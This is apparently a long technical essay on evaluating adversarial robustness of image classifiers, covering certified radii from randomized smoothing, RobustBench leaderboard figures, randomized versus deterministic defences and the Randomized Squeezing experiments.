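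The formula fails when no attack succeeds, since it gives 0 ± 0. Instead, one can calculate how high the true rate would have to be to make such a result unlikely. If the attack succeeds on each image with probability p, the chance of no successes in 100 images is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% at p ≈ 0.03. Zero successes on 100 images therefore can't rule out a success rate of 3%.

Repeating the game on the same images doesn't make the estimated success rate much more precise. The 200 repetitions by Sharad and colleagues average out the noise that their defence adds, but the 20,000 results are not independent because they come from only 100 images. Estimating a rate near 30% to within one percentage point takes about 8,100 images. Even then, the confidence interval covers only sampling error, and a better attack can have a success rate far outside it.

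### Certificates

For some classifiers one can prove that no x′ within a certain distance of an image changes the label. The distance is called the certified radius. Randomized smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, provides such proofs for the L2 distance. The noise in this majority-vote defence is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the smoothed classifier returns whichever label is most likely under it. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed label can't change within the radius

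R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Suppose σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the noisy copies of an image get the label "3" with probability 0.9 and "8" with probability 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

This works because moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so no label can gain or lose much probability. In the worst case, p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At r = 0.4, that is Φ(1.28 − 0.8) ≈ 0.68, so "8" can have a probability of at most 0.32. At r = 0.64, both labels could have probability 0.5, so the guarantee no longer holds.

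This argument holds however the attacker finds x′, even with the full code, unlimited queries and unlimited computing time. Suppose the smoothed classifier labels 45 of 100 test images correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Then no attacker can score above 0.55 at N = 100. If the best known attack succeeds on 40 images, including those the classifier mislabels without an attack, robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. The certificates give no useful limit for an attacker who may choose 55 images or fewer.

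A radius of 0.64 is also small when the change is spread over a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. Changing all of them by the same amount c gives an L2 distance of √3072 × c, or about 55c. The certificate therefore covers a uniform change of up to about 0.012, or 3 levels out of 255. A budget of 8 levels under L∞ allows L2 distances of up to 1.74, far outside the certified region. Raising σ to 1 would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to label. If p_A fell to 0.74 and p_B rose to 0.26, the radius would return to 0.64.

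The probabilities also have to be estimated. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "3", a cautious lower bound on p_A, at 99.9% confidence, is about 0.87. Taking p_B to be at most 0.13, the radius shrinks to 0.56, and the certificate still has a small chance of being wrong. The proof also applies to a classifier that uses the exact probabilities, while a deployed classifier takes a vote over a limited number of copies. This difference let the persistent attacker of Lucas and colleagues wait for a vote that happened to come out wrong.

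Finally, a certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same. Sharad and colleagues object that certificates hold only around the original image, so one can certify only test inputs. This seems slightly too strong, since anyone can run the smoothing procedure on a new photograph. But nobody has recorded the correct label of that photograph, and a large radius around a wrong label doesn't help the defender. The programs that check such guarantees for neural networks can also have bugs. Talluri mentions a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

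### Reading a leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers, and its best-known table has the heading "CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 8/255, Untargeted, AutoAttack". With the help of the rules on RobustBench about which models it admits, one can read this as a description of a game:

| Part of the game | Setting |
|---|---|
| Natural samples X | the CIFAR-10 test images |
| Chosen samples N | one for every test image |
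| Distance and budget | L∞, 8 levels out of 255 |
| Success condition | any wrong label |
| Attacker | AutoAttack, which combines white-box and black-box attacks |
| Classifiers admitted | no randomness and no optimization loop when labelling an input, except for defences with provable guarantees |

These settings nearly meet the conditions under which the game's output equals the robust risk. They fall short mainly in the attacker, because AutoAttack is a fixed set of methods.

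In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 robust models on the leaderboard. The newest dated from 2024, so even the latest figures describe fairly old classifiers. The table gives the model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each category. The last column, computed from the two before it, is the attack's success rate on images that the model labels correctly without an attack.

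| Dataset and budget | Models | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Success on correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

This doesn't show that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CIFAR-100 classifiers, because the ImageNet attacker has half the budget and the labels and images are different.

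All four models use MeanSparse, an extra step that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench also lists the same network without MeanSparse, along with the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved:

| CIFAR-10 model | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without MeanSparse | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| With MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |

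Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse lowers the attacker's success rate from 26.29% to 24.72%, so it is 0.94-effective. Under the best known attack, it raises the rate to 26.90%, and ρ is 1.02. This stronger attack is a version of projected gradient descent that uses smooth approximations in place of steps whose gradients are unhelpful. Over 10,000 test images, the sampling error on the difference between two such models is about 1.2 percentage points if the results are treated as independent. The 0.61-point rise under the best known attack may therefore be chance, but there is certainly no sign of a gain in robustness. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse raises AutoAttack accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78% but accuracy under the best known attack falls from 42.66% to 42.25%.

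Bunzel calls the MeanSparse model the most robust on CIFAR-10, based on the AutoAttack column. As of April 2026, the leaderboard itself ranks it second, behind the plain network. The leaderboard's maintainers anticipated this kind of problem, and their paper, *RobustBench*, invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular model so that new defences don't become too well adapted to AutoAttack. Talluri cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

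Robust accuracy has improved, but slowly. In late 2020 the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table was 65.87%, about 8 points below the plain network's 73.71%. The same 2020 table included four published defences that AutoAttack had reduced to less than 2%, barely better than the 0.00% scored by an undefended network.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The best standard CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.50% of natural images correctly, against 93.60% for the MeanSparse model. Suppose a fraction a of all inputs are attacks within the budget, and that the standard classifier mislabels all of them while the robust one labels 73.10% of them correctly. The standard classifier then labels 99.50 × (1 − a) percent of all inputs correctly, and the robust one 93.60 × (1 − a) + 73.10 × a. The two are equal at a = 5.90/79.00, or about 7.5%. If attacks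 are rarer than that, the standard classifier makes fewer mistakes, which makes it the better choice if all mistakes are equally harmful. For a spam filter or a face-recognition gate, however, one successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary error.

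## Stating that an attack's success is unpredictable

An attacker whose success rate is 50% may have two samples that always work and two that never do, or four samples that each work half the time. In the first case, the attacker can find out which two to keep. Sharad and colleagues based their 2018 argument for randomized defences on this difference. Against a deterministic classifier, an attacker can alter an image gradually, watch the labels, and stop at the first wrong one. That sample keeps working until someone retrains the classifier. If the classifier draws fresh random values at each call, the same sample may fail the next time. A defence can therefore try both to reduce how many samples work and to keep the attacker from knowing which ones will.

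### The threshold and the advantage

To express this in EV-CSA, Sharad and colleagues add a threshold τ, the success rate that an application treats as a breach. The attacker's advantage is its probability of reaching that rate:

advantage = Pr[n/N ≥ τ]

The probability is over the random choices of both the classifier and the attacker. If both are deterministic, the game has only one possible outcome, so the advantage is 1 if that outcome reaches τ and 0 if it doesn't. If the classifier was deterministic in the run with scanned digits, which ended at 2/4, the advantage is 1 at τ = 0.5 and 0 at τ = 0.75.

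With a randomized classifier, the advantage can also lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the four samples succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the advantage is 0.96 at τ = 0.25, 0.55 at τ = 0.5, 0.09 at τ = 0.75 and 0 at τ = 1.

An attacker can have an advantage between 0 and 1 and still know whether its attack will succeed. Against a deterministic classifier, for example, it might toss a fair coin to decide whether to submit a set of samples that all work or a set that all fail. Its advantage at τ = 1 is ½, but the attacker knows the result once the coin has landed.

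### Unpredictability, in words and in numbers

The May 2019 version of the paper says it will define unpredictability alongside robustness, but it formally defines only the advantage and the comparison of success rates that makes one classifier "more robust" than another. It describes unpredictability in words, saying that an attacker who has found a successful sample has no guarantee that it will succeed every time. The 2020 edition keeps the robustness comparison and still does not formally define unpredictability. It illustrates the idea with a chart of 100 adversarial samples per attack, shaded by how often each one succeeds. Without noise, every sample either always succeeds or always fails, whereas with noise many succeed only some of the time.

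The advantage can't replace the missing definition, because it is also low when attacks fail. Suppose N = 25, τ = 1, and a deterministic classifier is vulnerable on exactly 24 images. The advantage is then 0, although the attacker can predict every result.

One could fill the gap by considering one sample at a time. Let β be the highest success probability that an attacker, with stated knowledge and a stated number of queries, can reach with any one sample within the budget. This is the best attacker's advantage at N = 1 and τ = 1. If the attacker can find a working sample against a deterministic classifier, β is 1. If β is 0.6, no sample is reliable. If the classifier draws fresh random values at each call, the expected success rate over N samples is at most β, and the probability that all of them succeed is at most β^N. A classifier that nobody can fool has β = 0, so the attack's failure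 is fully predictable, which does not harm the defender.

### Twenty-five samples

If N samples each succeed with probability p, independently of one another, the advantage is p^N when all of them must succeed and 1 − (1 − p)^N when one success is enough. For N = 25:

| Success probability p | All 25 must succeed | At least 13 must succeed | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.0000002 | 0.93 |
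| 0.4 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.15 | almost 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.000003 | 0.85 | almost 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

At p = 0.9 the attacker has only a 7% chance of a perfect score, yet its expected success rate is still 90%.

Whether adding noise helps the attacker or the defender also depends on the threshold. Suppose noise lowers the success rate of every sample that always worked to 90% and raises the success rate of every sample that never worked to 10%. If an attacker has 25 samples that always worked and needs all of them to succeed, its advantage falls from 1 to 0.07. If it has 25 samples that never worked and needs only one to succeed, its advantage rises from 0 to 0.93.

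Sharad and colleagues use N = 25 and τ = 1. Their attacker sends each candidate to Classify many times, estimates how often it succeeds, and submits the 25 candidates with the highest estimates. The advantage is the product of the 25 success probabilities. For one attack on scanned digits, the advantage is 1 without noise and falls to 0.55, 0.1 and 0.05 as the noise level increases.

With the last figure, the attacker still expects at least 22 of its 25 samples to succeed, even though the figure looks like a near-complete defence. The geometric mean of the 25 probabilities is the 25th root of 0.05, about 0.89, and the ordinary mean can't be lower. β is therefore at least about 0.89, which would be disastrous for a spam filter.

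They justify τ = 1 with PIN or password authentication, where the system limits the number of failed attempts. That example seems to support a lower threshold. A system that allows three attempts lets the attacker in at the first correct one, so the threshold should be one success in three. With p = 0.1, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A threshold of 1 would fit a login that shows the classifier 25 images in a row and requires a particular answer to each.

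The product formula also assumes that the attacker's estimates are exact. If an attacker has 1,000 samples that each succeed with probability 0.8, and can call Classify ten times on each, about 107 of them will succeed every time, because 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107. An attacker that picks 25 of these will believe its advantage is 1, but its actual advantage is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.004. With 100 calls per sample, practically none of the 1,000 would succeed every time. A classifier's unpredictability therefore depends on the query limit, which EV-CSA doesn't set.

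### Attackers who try again

In EV-CSA an attacker gets one scored attempt per starting sample, so the advantage leaves out anyone who resubmits a failed image. To include them, the scorer could run the classifier up to k times on each submission and count a success if any of the labels meets the success condition. Each sample then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that all N succeed is

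(1 − (1 − p)^k)^N

With p = 0.9 and N = 25, this is 0.07 for k = 1, 0.78 for k = 2 and 0.98 for k = 3, so a single retry per image removes most of the protection.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that a randomized classifier is always more vulnerable to their persistent attacker than a deterministic version that reuses one random draw. This holds on average but not for every image. Suppose a randomized classifier labels each of 100 images correctly with probability 0.99. The deterministic version is expected to mislabel one of them, and it will mislabel that image on every attempt, so the randomized version would have been better for that image. Over 50 attempts per image, however, the randomized version mislabels about 40 of the 100 at least once, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

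Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) replied the same year in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They accept that repeated attempts make an attack easier whenever the probability of a correct label is below 1. But unlike Lucas and colleagues, they measure expected accuracy, the classifier's long-run average over single attempts. Lucas and colleagues say their model fits cases where queries need few resources and carry little risk, while one success is worth a lot. Expected accuracy fits cases where each error does about the same harm.

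### Fresh random values or a fixed key

In the defence by Sharad and colleagues, the classifier draws a new random key at every call, and a pseudorandom generator (an algorithm that expands a short random value into a long, random-looking sequence) turns the key into noise for every pixel. An attacker who could predict the noise would have broken the generator. But the attacker doesn't need to predict the noise if nearly all noise patterns produce a wrong label, so the generator's security puts no limit on β.

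A defender could instead choose one noise pattern, keep it secret and add it to every image. Or it could compute the noise from a secret key and the image itself, so that each image always gets the same noise but different images get different noise. The options differ in how the classifier responds to repeated queries:

| Source of the noise | Same image again | Image with one pixel changed | A sample that Classify has mislabelled once |
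|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh values at each call | new draw | new draw | may fail next time |
| One secret pattern for all images | same label | usually the same label | works every time |
| Secret key combined with the image | same label | new draw | works every time |

When each call uses fresh values, an attacker can estimate an image's success probability by submitting it repeatedly. The 2018 paper *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* simulates an attacker who uses this by submitting every probe several times and discarding those with inconsistent answers, which raised the measured attack rate by 16.7%. Even five calls separate good samples from mediocre ones. A sample that works 95% of the time succeeds on all five calls with probability 0.77, compared with 0.03 for one that works half the time.

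If the noise pattern is fixed, one call is enough to learn whether a sample works, and further calls can reveal the pattern itself. In the toy classifier that rounds one pixel to black or white at 0.50, let the secret noise be a fixed number between −0.1 and +0.1. If it is 0.03, the label changes at a brightness of 0.47. The attacker can find this point by repeatedly halving the interval, learning the secret to within 0.001 after eight queries. If the noise is fresh at every call, the point moves each time, so the same search reveals only the range of the noise.

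Computing the noise from the image as well prevents this search but helps the attacker more, because it can now find altered images that work every time. If each slightly different version of an altered image has a 10% chance of working, the attacker needs about ten queries on average to find one that does. With about 250 queries it can collect 25 such samples, and it is then certain to reach τ = 1. With fresh noise and p = 0.1, the chance that all 25 samples work would be 10⁻²⁵.

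A fixed secret helps against an attacker who has no access to Classify and so can't check its samples. But the p^N formula no longer applies, because all samples are classified under the same secret. In the extreme case, every sample succeeds under 90% of the possible secrets and none succeeds under the other 10%. The expected success rate is still 0.9, but the advantage at N = 25 and τ = 1 is 0.9 instead of 0.07.

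*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a randomized classifier can be made deterministic without losing performance, by drawing a set of random values in advance and taking a majority vote over them at every call. The vote can even improve accuracy. If a single draw gives the correct label with probability 0.6, a majority of 101 draws is correct with probability about 0.98. But the majority is almost always wrong if a single draw is correct with probability 0.4.

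Lucas and colleagues tested frozen noise against white-box attackers using projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10. For randomized smoothing, the frozen and fresh versions were equally robust once each vote used about five noisy copies. They also found almost no difference for a defence that adds noise and then nudges the image towards more natural-looking ones. DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, was the exception:

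| Noise in DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The same at every call | 67% |
| Alternating between two patterns | 83% |
| Fresh at every call | 88% |

Lucas and colleagues stress that the frozen version keeps 76% of the robustness, so most of it comes from the cleaning step. The difference looks larger when measured by the error rate, which rises from 12% to 33%. Some of that may reflect the difficulty of optimising an attack against changing noise, and a better attack might close part of the gap.

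They advise defenders to avoid randomness where possible, and otherwise to test a deterministic version as well. For randomized smoothing, this means freezing the noise. If the attacker knows the frozen noise, the certificate no longer holds, because its proof requires noise that is independent of the attacker's choice. It is also an open question how much knowing a fixed seed (the number from which a program generates its noise) helps an attacker. Until that is answered, the argument for long-lived secret keys in classifiers relies mostly on an analogy with cryptography.

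### Can randomness beat every deterministic classifier?

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized mixture does better against the strongest attack. Freezing one defence's noise can't establish this, because a different deterministic classifier might still match the best randomized one. The theorem covers classification with two labels and an attacker who is penalized either for each input it changes or for the size of the changes.

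The argument depends on the penalty. Suppose again that the classifier labels grey patches "dark" below a brightness of 50 and "light" above it, and that the attacker has a budget of 10. A penalized attacker moves only the dark patches between 40 and 50, because the other dark patches are out of reach. It leaves the few light patches in that range alone because the classifier already gets them wrong. After the attack, nearly every patch left between 40 and 50 is light, so the defender would do better to label that range "light". The attacker then changes its moves, and the defender wants to change its labels again. No pair of fixed strategies is stable, but the defender can make it harder for the attacker to pick one best response by choosing at random between the two labellings.

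An attacker without a penalty can push every patch towards the boundary, even when this doesn't help, and the defender may have no useful reply. Pinot and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic and give an example in which the game with this attacker does have a stable solution. EV-CSA doesn't penalise changes within the budget, so their theorem doesn't apply to it directly. In their experiments, a mixture of two networks kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adapted attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite later work that found the existing training methods for such mixtures inadequate.

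Gnecco Heredia and colleagues drop the penalty and reach the opposite result for two labels. They show that for any randomized classifier, some deterministic classifier has no higher adversarial risk. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomized spam filter labels email x as spam. The deterministic version labels x as spam whenever h(x) is above some cut-off α. Suppose attackers can lower h to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for three spam emails and raise it to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 for three legitimate ones. The randomized filter makes 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.1 errors on average, or 35% of the six emails. With α = 0.5, the deterministic filter gets only the first email wrong, an error rate of 17%.

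This works in general because the deterministic filters, averaged uniformly over cut-offs α between 0 and 1, are no worse than the randomized one, and the best cut-off is at least as good as the average. For example, the email at h = 0.3 gets the right label for 30% of cut-offs, so its average error is 0.7, the same as with the randomized filter. To use the best cut-off, however, the defender needs h(x), which usually means running the randomized classifier many times per input.

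The theorem concerns average error and doesn't extend to the advantage. Consider a randomized classifier for "3" and "8" that labels natural images correctly 95% of the time, but an attacker can alter any image so that the classifier is wrong 60% of the time. With a suitable cut-off, the deterministic version labels all natural images correctly and resists every attack on a "3", but an attack succeeds on every "8". If the digits are equally common, its risk under attack is 50%, lower than the randomized classifier's 60%. Yet an attacker who may choose 25 images can pick 25 eights and reach τ = 1 with certainty. Against the randomized classifier, the attacker's chance of doing so is 0.6²⁵, or about 3 in a million. If the attacker may try each image five times, the chance rises to 77%.

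### Mixtures of the networks one actually has

The best deterministic classifier may be impossible to build, but a defender with a few trained networks can still ask whether choosing between them at random works better than always using the best one. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) defines such a mixture by giving each network a fixed probability of being chosen. The choice doesn't depend on the input, and no attacker can influence it.

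In the paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the answer depends on what they call the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins by guessing which side of a coin the other has chosen. For each image, it is the share of networks that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share it can fool with a single alteration. They prove that

risk of the mixture = average risk of its networks − average gap

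Suppose a mixture classifies ten images, using network A or network B with equal probability. The attacker can fool each network on the same four images, so each network's risk is 0.40. On one of these images, a single alteration fools both networks, but the other three require a different alteration for each network. The gap is ½ on those three images and averages 0.15 over all ten, so the mixture's risk is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25.

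The gain can disappear if B is much weaker than A. Suppose the attacker can fool B on eight images, including the four that fool A, and that fooling A on any of those four takes a different alteration from fooling B. The average risk is then 0.60 and the average gap is 0.20, so the mixture's risk is 0.40, the same as A's alone. A mixture beats the best network only if the gap exceeds the risk added by sometimes using worse ones.

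In an extreme example from the same paper, each of infinitely many classifiers can be fooled on the same image, but no alteration fools more than one. Each classifier has a risk of 1, while a mixture spread evenly over all of them has a risk of 0, because the attacker has no chance of guessing which one the defender will draw. Real networks are unlikely to get near this result, since adversarial samples made for one often fool others.

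*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also proves that choosing a network at random can't be worse than using the worst network in the mixture. Averaging the networks' scores can be. Suppose there are two labels, and A gives the correct label a score of 0.6 on one image and 0.1 on another, while B does the reverse. Each network gets one image right. The average score of the correct label is 0.35 for both images, so the averaged classifier gets both wrong.

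### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, a randomized classifier can have lower risk than every deterministic one, even against an attacker without a penalty. Suppose a "3", a "5" and an "8" are equally common, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same blurred image, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each blurred image one label. To protect the "3", it has to answer "3" for both images that a "3" can turn into, so attacks on the "5" and the "8" succeed. It can therefore protect at most one of the three digits, and its risk is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability, so every attack succeeds half the time and the risk is 1/2.

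This example relies on the corrupted-instance test, which Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use throughout. Under that test, the same blurred image counts as a "3" or a "5" depending on where it came from. Under the error-region test, it has only one correct label, which a deterministic classifier could in principle give.

Randomness helps only if the conflicts also form a suitable pattern. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) analyses three classes that an attacker can move to one common point, and describes a robust classifier that gives each label there with probability 1/3. Its risk is 2/3. A classifier that always gives the first label has the same risk, since it gets one class right and two wrong. In the digits example, randomness helps because the conflicts form a ring of three. With two labels, a ring must alternate between them, so its length is even. The classifier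 can then decide every conflict in favour of the same label and misclassify half the images, the same fraction as if it tossed a coin.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use similar ideas from graph theory in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* to identify three structural conditions that the data must meet before randomness can improve robustness. They also construct several distributions on which randomness significantly lowers the best achievable risk. Their analysis covers discrete distributions, and a dataset that meets all three conditions may still gain nothing from a randomized classifier.

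## Testing defences in the game: what the experiments found

Between 2018 and 2020, Sharad and colleagues tested a randomized defence of their own and reversed their view of how it fares against a white-box attacker. The defence, first called Mix'n'Squeeze and later Randomized Squeezing, is the one described earlier, which adds noise between −δ and +δ to every pixel and then simplifies the image. It cuts off any value that leaves the brightness scale from 0 to 1, and in a colour image the red, green and blue values each get their own noise. The simplifying step is feature squeezing, a technique by Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi. The experiments use three kinds of squeezing:

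- Bit-depth reduction keeps fewer brightness levels. With 5 bits there are 32 levels, about 0.032 apart. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 16/31 ≈ 0.516, and so does the same pixel after an attacker has raised it to 0.53.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 pixels.
- Non-local means looks for similar patches in a wider area and averages them.

The network itself stays as it was, and its training involves no noise.

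The 2020 edition compares Randomized Squeezing with two other randomized defences. Cihang Xie and colleagues randomly resize each image and pad it with a random arrangement of zeros. Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Zhenqiang Gong randomly sample many slightly different images from a small cube around the original and return the label that most of them get.

### The claim of 2018

In the first version, Sharad and colleagues said they sought protection against white-box attackers. They argued that an attacker who can't predict the noise has to make changes large enough to overwhelm it, which is hard within a budget. Three tests supported this claim.

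In the test with N = 25 and τ = 1 described earlier, the advantage on scanned digits fell from 1 to as little as 0.05. For the colour datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, N was 50. But this attacker only selects the best of the samples already made for the undefended network, whereas a white-box attacker would make new ones to account for the noise.

Another test used adversarial images by Athalye and colleagues that still work when rotated. They failed against the defence. But Athalye and colleagues had optimised them over many rotations, whereas the defence adds pixel noise, so there was no particular reason to expect the images to survive it.

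The remaining test came closest to a white-box attack. Warren He and colleagues had designed an attack against feature squeezing itself, which looks for images that stay adversarial after squeezing. On 100 MNIST digits it had defeated squeezing almost completely, and noise seemed to undo the damage:

| Squeezing | δ | Accuracy under attack, no noise | With noise | Accuracy on unaltered digits, no noise | With noise |
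|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 0.2 | 1% | 96.05% | 100% | 100% |
| Median 2×2 | 0.5 | 0% | 70.20% | 100% | 96.35% |
| Median 3×3 | 0.5 | 0% | 73.75% | 100% | 94.00% |

The attack accounted for the squeezing, but the description gives no sign that it averaged over the noise. By May 2019 the paper listed the attack among gray-box strategies and claimed better robustness only against black-box and gray-box attackers.

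### Gray-box results

The main experiments use 11 attacks, with 100 adversarial samples for each and 200 repetitions to average out the noise. Only CIFAR-10 has all 11. MNIST lacks DeepFool, whose altered digits people could no longer recognise, and ImageNet lacks both forms of JSMA, which needed too much memory. The ImageNet averages therefore cover nine attacks. The table gives the average accuracy on adversarial samples and the accuracy on legitimate ones, each without and with noise:

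| Dataset | Squeezing | Adversarial samples | Legitimate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit | 62.70% → 60.98% | 99.33% → 99.31% |
| MNIST | Median 2×2 | 48.10% → 44.68% | 99.28% → 97.54% |
| MNIST | Median 3×3 | 55.30% → 56.83% | 98.95% → 97.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit | 20.55% → 49.19% | 94.55% → 85.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 44.82% → 48.92% | 93.11% → 81.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median 2×2 | 77.27% → 78.36% | 89.29% → 86.80% |
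| CIFAR-10 | Non-local means | 53.00% → 60.58% | 91.18% → 90.90% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit | 30.56% → 67.97% | 69.40% → 63.00% |
| ImageNet | 4-bit | 52.11% → 67.88% | 68.00% → 61.00% |
| ImageNet | Median 2×2 | 68.11% → 66.46% | 65.40% → 57.00% |
| ImageNet | Median 3×3 | 67.22% → 62.00% | 62.10% → 52.50% |
| ImageNet | Non-local means | 57.11% → 68.71% | 65.40% → 64.50% |

The large gains are in the rows for 5-bit squeezing, which is the weakest defence without noise on both colour datasets. Noise lowered accuracy on legitimate samples in all twelve rows and on adversarial samples in four of them. On ImageNet, 2×2 median smoothing without noise is slightly more accurate than 5-bit squeezing with noise on both adversarial samples (68.11% against 67.97%) and legitimate samples (65.40% against 63.00%), but it lacks the unpredictability that noise provides.

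The 2020 edition also includes an ImageNet row for noise without squeezing, which scores 67.82%. Adding 5-bit squeezing gains only 0.15 percentage points, so nearly all the effect of combining noise with bit-depth reduction on ImageNet comes from the noise. This is probably because the noise is large compared with the gaps between brightness levels. At δ = 0.1, a pixel's noisy value can land anywhere in a range 0.2 wide, which covers about six of the 32 levels, so rounding it to the nearest level makes little difference.

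Noise also helped much more against some attacks than others. With 5-bit squeezing and noise on ImageNet, accuracy was 34.86% under the fast gradient sign method and 54.97% under its iterative version, but between 76.97% and 80.31% under the Carlini-Wagner attacks that use L2 or L∞. Carlini-Wagner attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so their samples tend to lie just past the boundary, where a little noise can push them back. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in a single step. A defence can thus score well because the attacker made only small changes, and that attacker would have made larger ones had it known about the noise.

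On MNIST, adding noise before 1-bit squeezing barely helped against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. Accuracy under the two L0 versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 0% to 1.39% and 0.42%. If the attacker turns a black pixel (0) white (1), noise of at most 0.2 leaves it at 0.8 or above, and squeezing rounds it back to 1. Median smoothing handles such a pixel better because it replaces the pixel's value with the median of its neighbourhood, which a single outlier barely affects.

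Sharad and colleagues found that adding noise helps only up to a point. With 1-bit squeezing, accuracy drops drastically once δ passes a certain value, and the attacker's advantage rises again. When δ is 0.5 or less, the noise can't push a pure black pixel past the rounding threshold of 0.5. At δ = 0.6, the noise exceeds 0.5 in 0.1/1.2, or about 8%, of draws. A digit has 784 pixels, most of them black, so up to 65 of them turn white at every call.

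### Reading the accuracy columns

The ImageNet accuracies with 5-bit squeezing and noise, 67.97% on adversarial samples and 63.00% on legitimate ones, aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of images. The adversarial samples were made from images that the network labelled correctly, while the legitimate samples also include images it gets wrong without an attack. A fair comparison would need the accuracy on the same starting images with noise but no attack, which the tables don't give.

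The drop in legitimate accuracy on ImageNet, from 69.40% to 63.00%, is also uncertain. The paper uses only 200 legitimate ImageNet images, to limit computation. A deterministic classifier cannot score 69.40% on 200 images, because that would mean classifying 138.8 of them correctly. The figure without noise must therefore come from another set, presumably the one that the inventors of feature squeezing used. With 200 images, the 63.00% figure has a 95% margin of error of about 6.7 points, slightly more than the reported drop of 6.4. On CIFAR-10, the paper uses 10,000 legitimate images, and the drop from 94.55% to 85.03% is far too large to be chance.

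Whether such a drop is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. For 4-bit squeezing on CIFAR-10, noise raises accuracy by 4.10 points on adversarial samples and lowers it by 11.84 on legitimate ones, so it reduces total errors only if attacks make up more than 11.84/15.94, or about 74%, of inputs. For 5-bit squeezing, the break-even point is 9.52/38.16, or about 25%.

None of these tables reports the output of EV-CSA, the success rate n/N. They report accuracy, which counts every wrong label as a failure of the classifier. For an untargeted attack the success rate is simply 100% minus the accuracy. For a targeted attack it can be anything from zero up to that figure, because a wrong label may not be the target. Of the nine ImageNet attacks, six are targeted and three (the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and DeepFool) are not. For 5-bit squeezing with noise, the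 error rates under those three are 65.14%, 45.03% and 29.27%. If no targeted sample ever hit its target, the average success rate over the nine attacks would be

(65.14 + 45.03 + 29.27) / 9 ≈ 15.5%

and if every wrong label was the target, it would be 100 − 67.97 ≈ 32.0%. Without noise, the same calculation gives a range from 30.8% to 69.4%. The two ranges barely overlap, so the success rate almost certainly fell, but it may have fallen by a few points or by fifty.

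The paper's formula for the attacker's advantage is loose in the same way. It multiplies the probabilities that each sample gets any wrong label, even for targeted attacks, where the advantage can only be lower.

### The white-box test of 2020

In the 2020 edition, Sharad and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and tested 100 ImageNet images, each with a random target label. The attacker defeated Randomized Squeezing and the other two randomized defences, though it needed more iterations and larger changes to the images than against an undefended network. This is a strong result because random targets are harder to reach than labels the attacker chooses.

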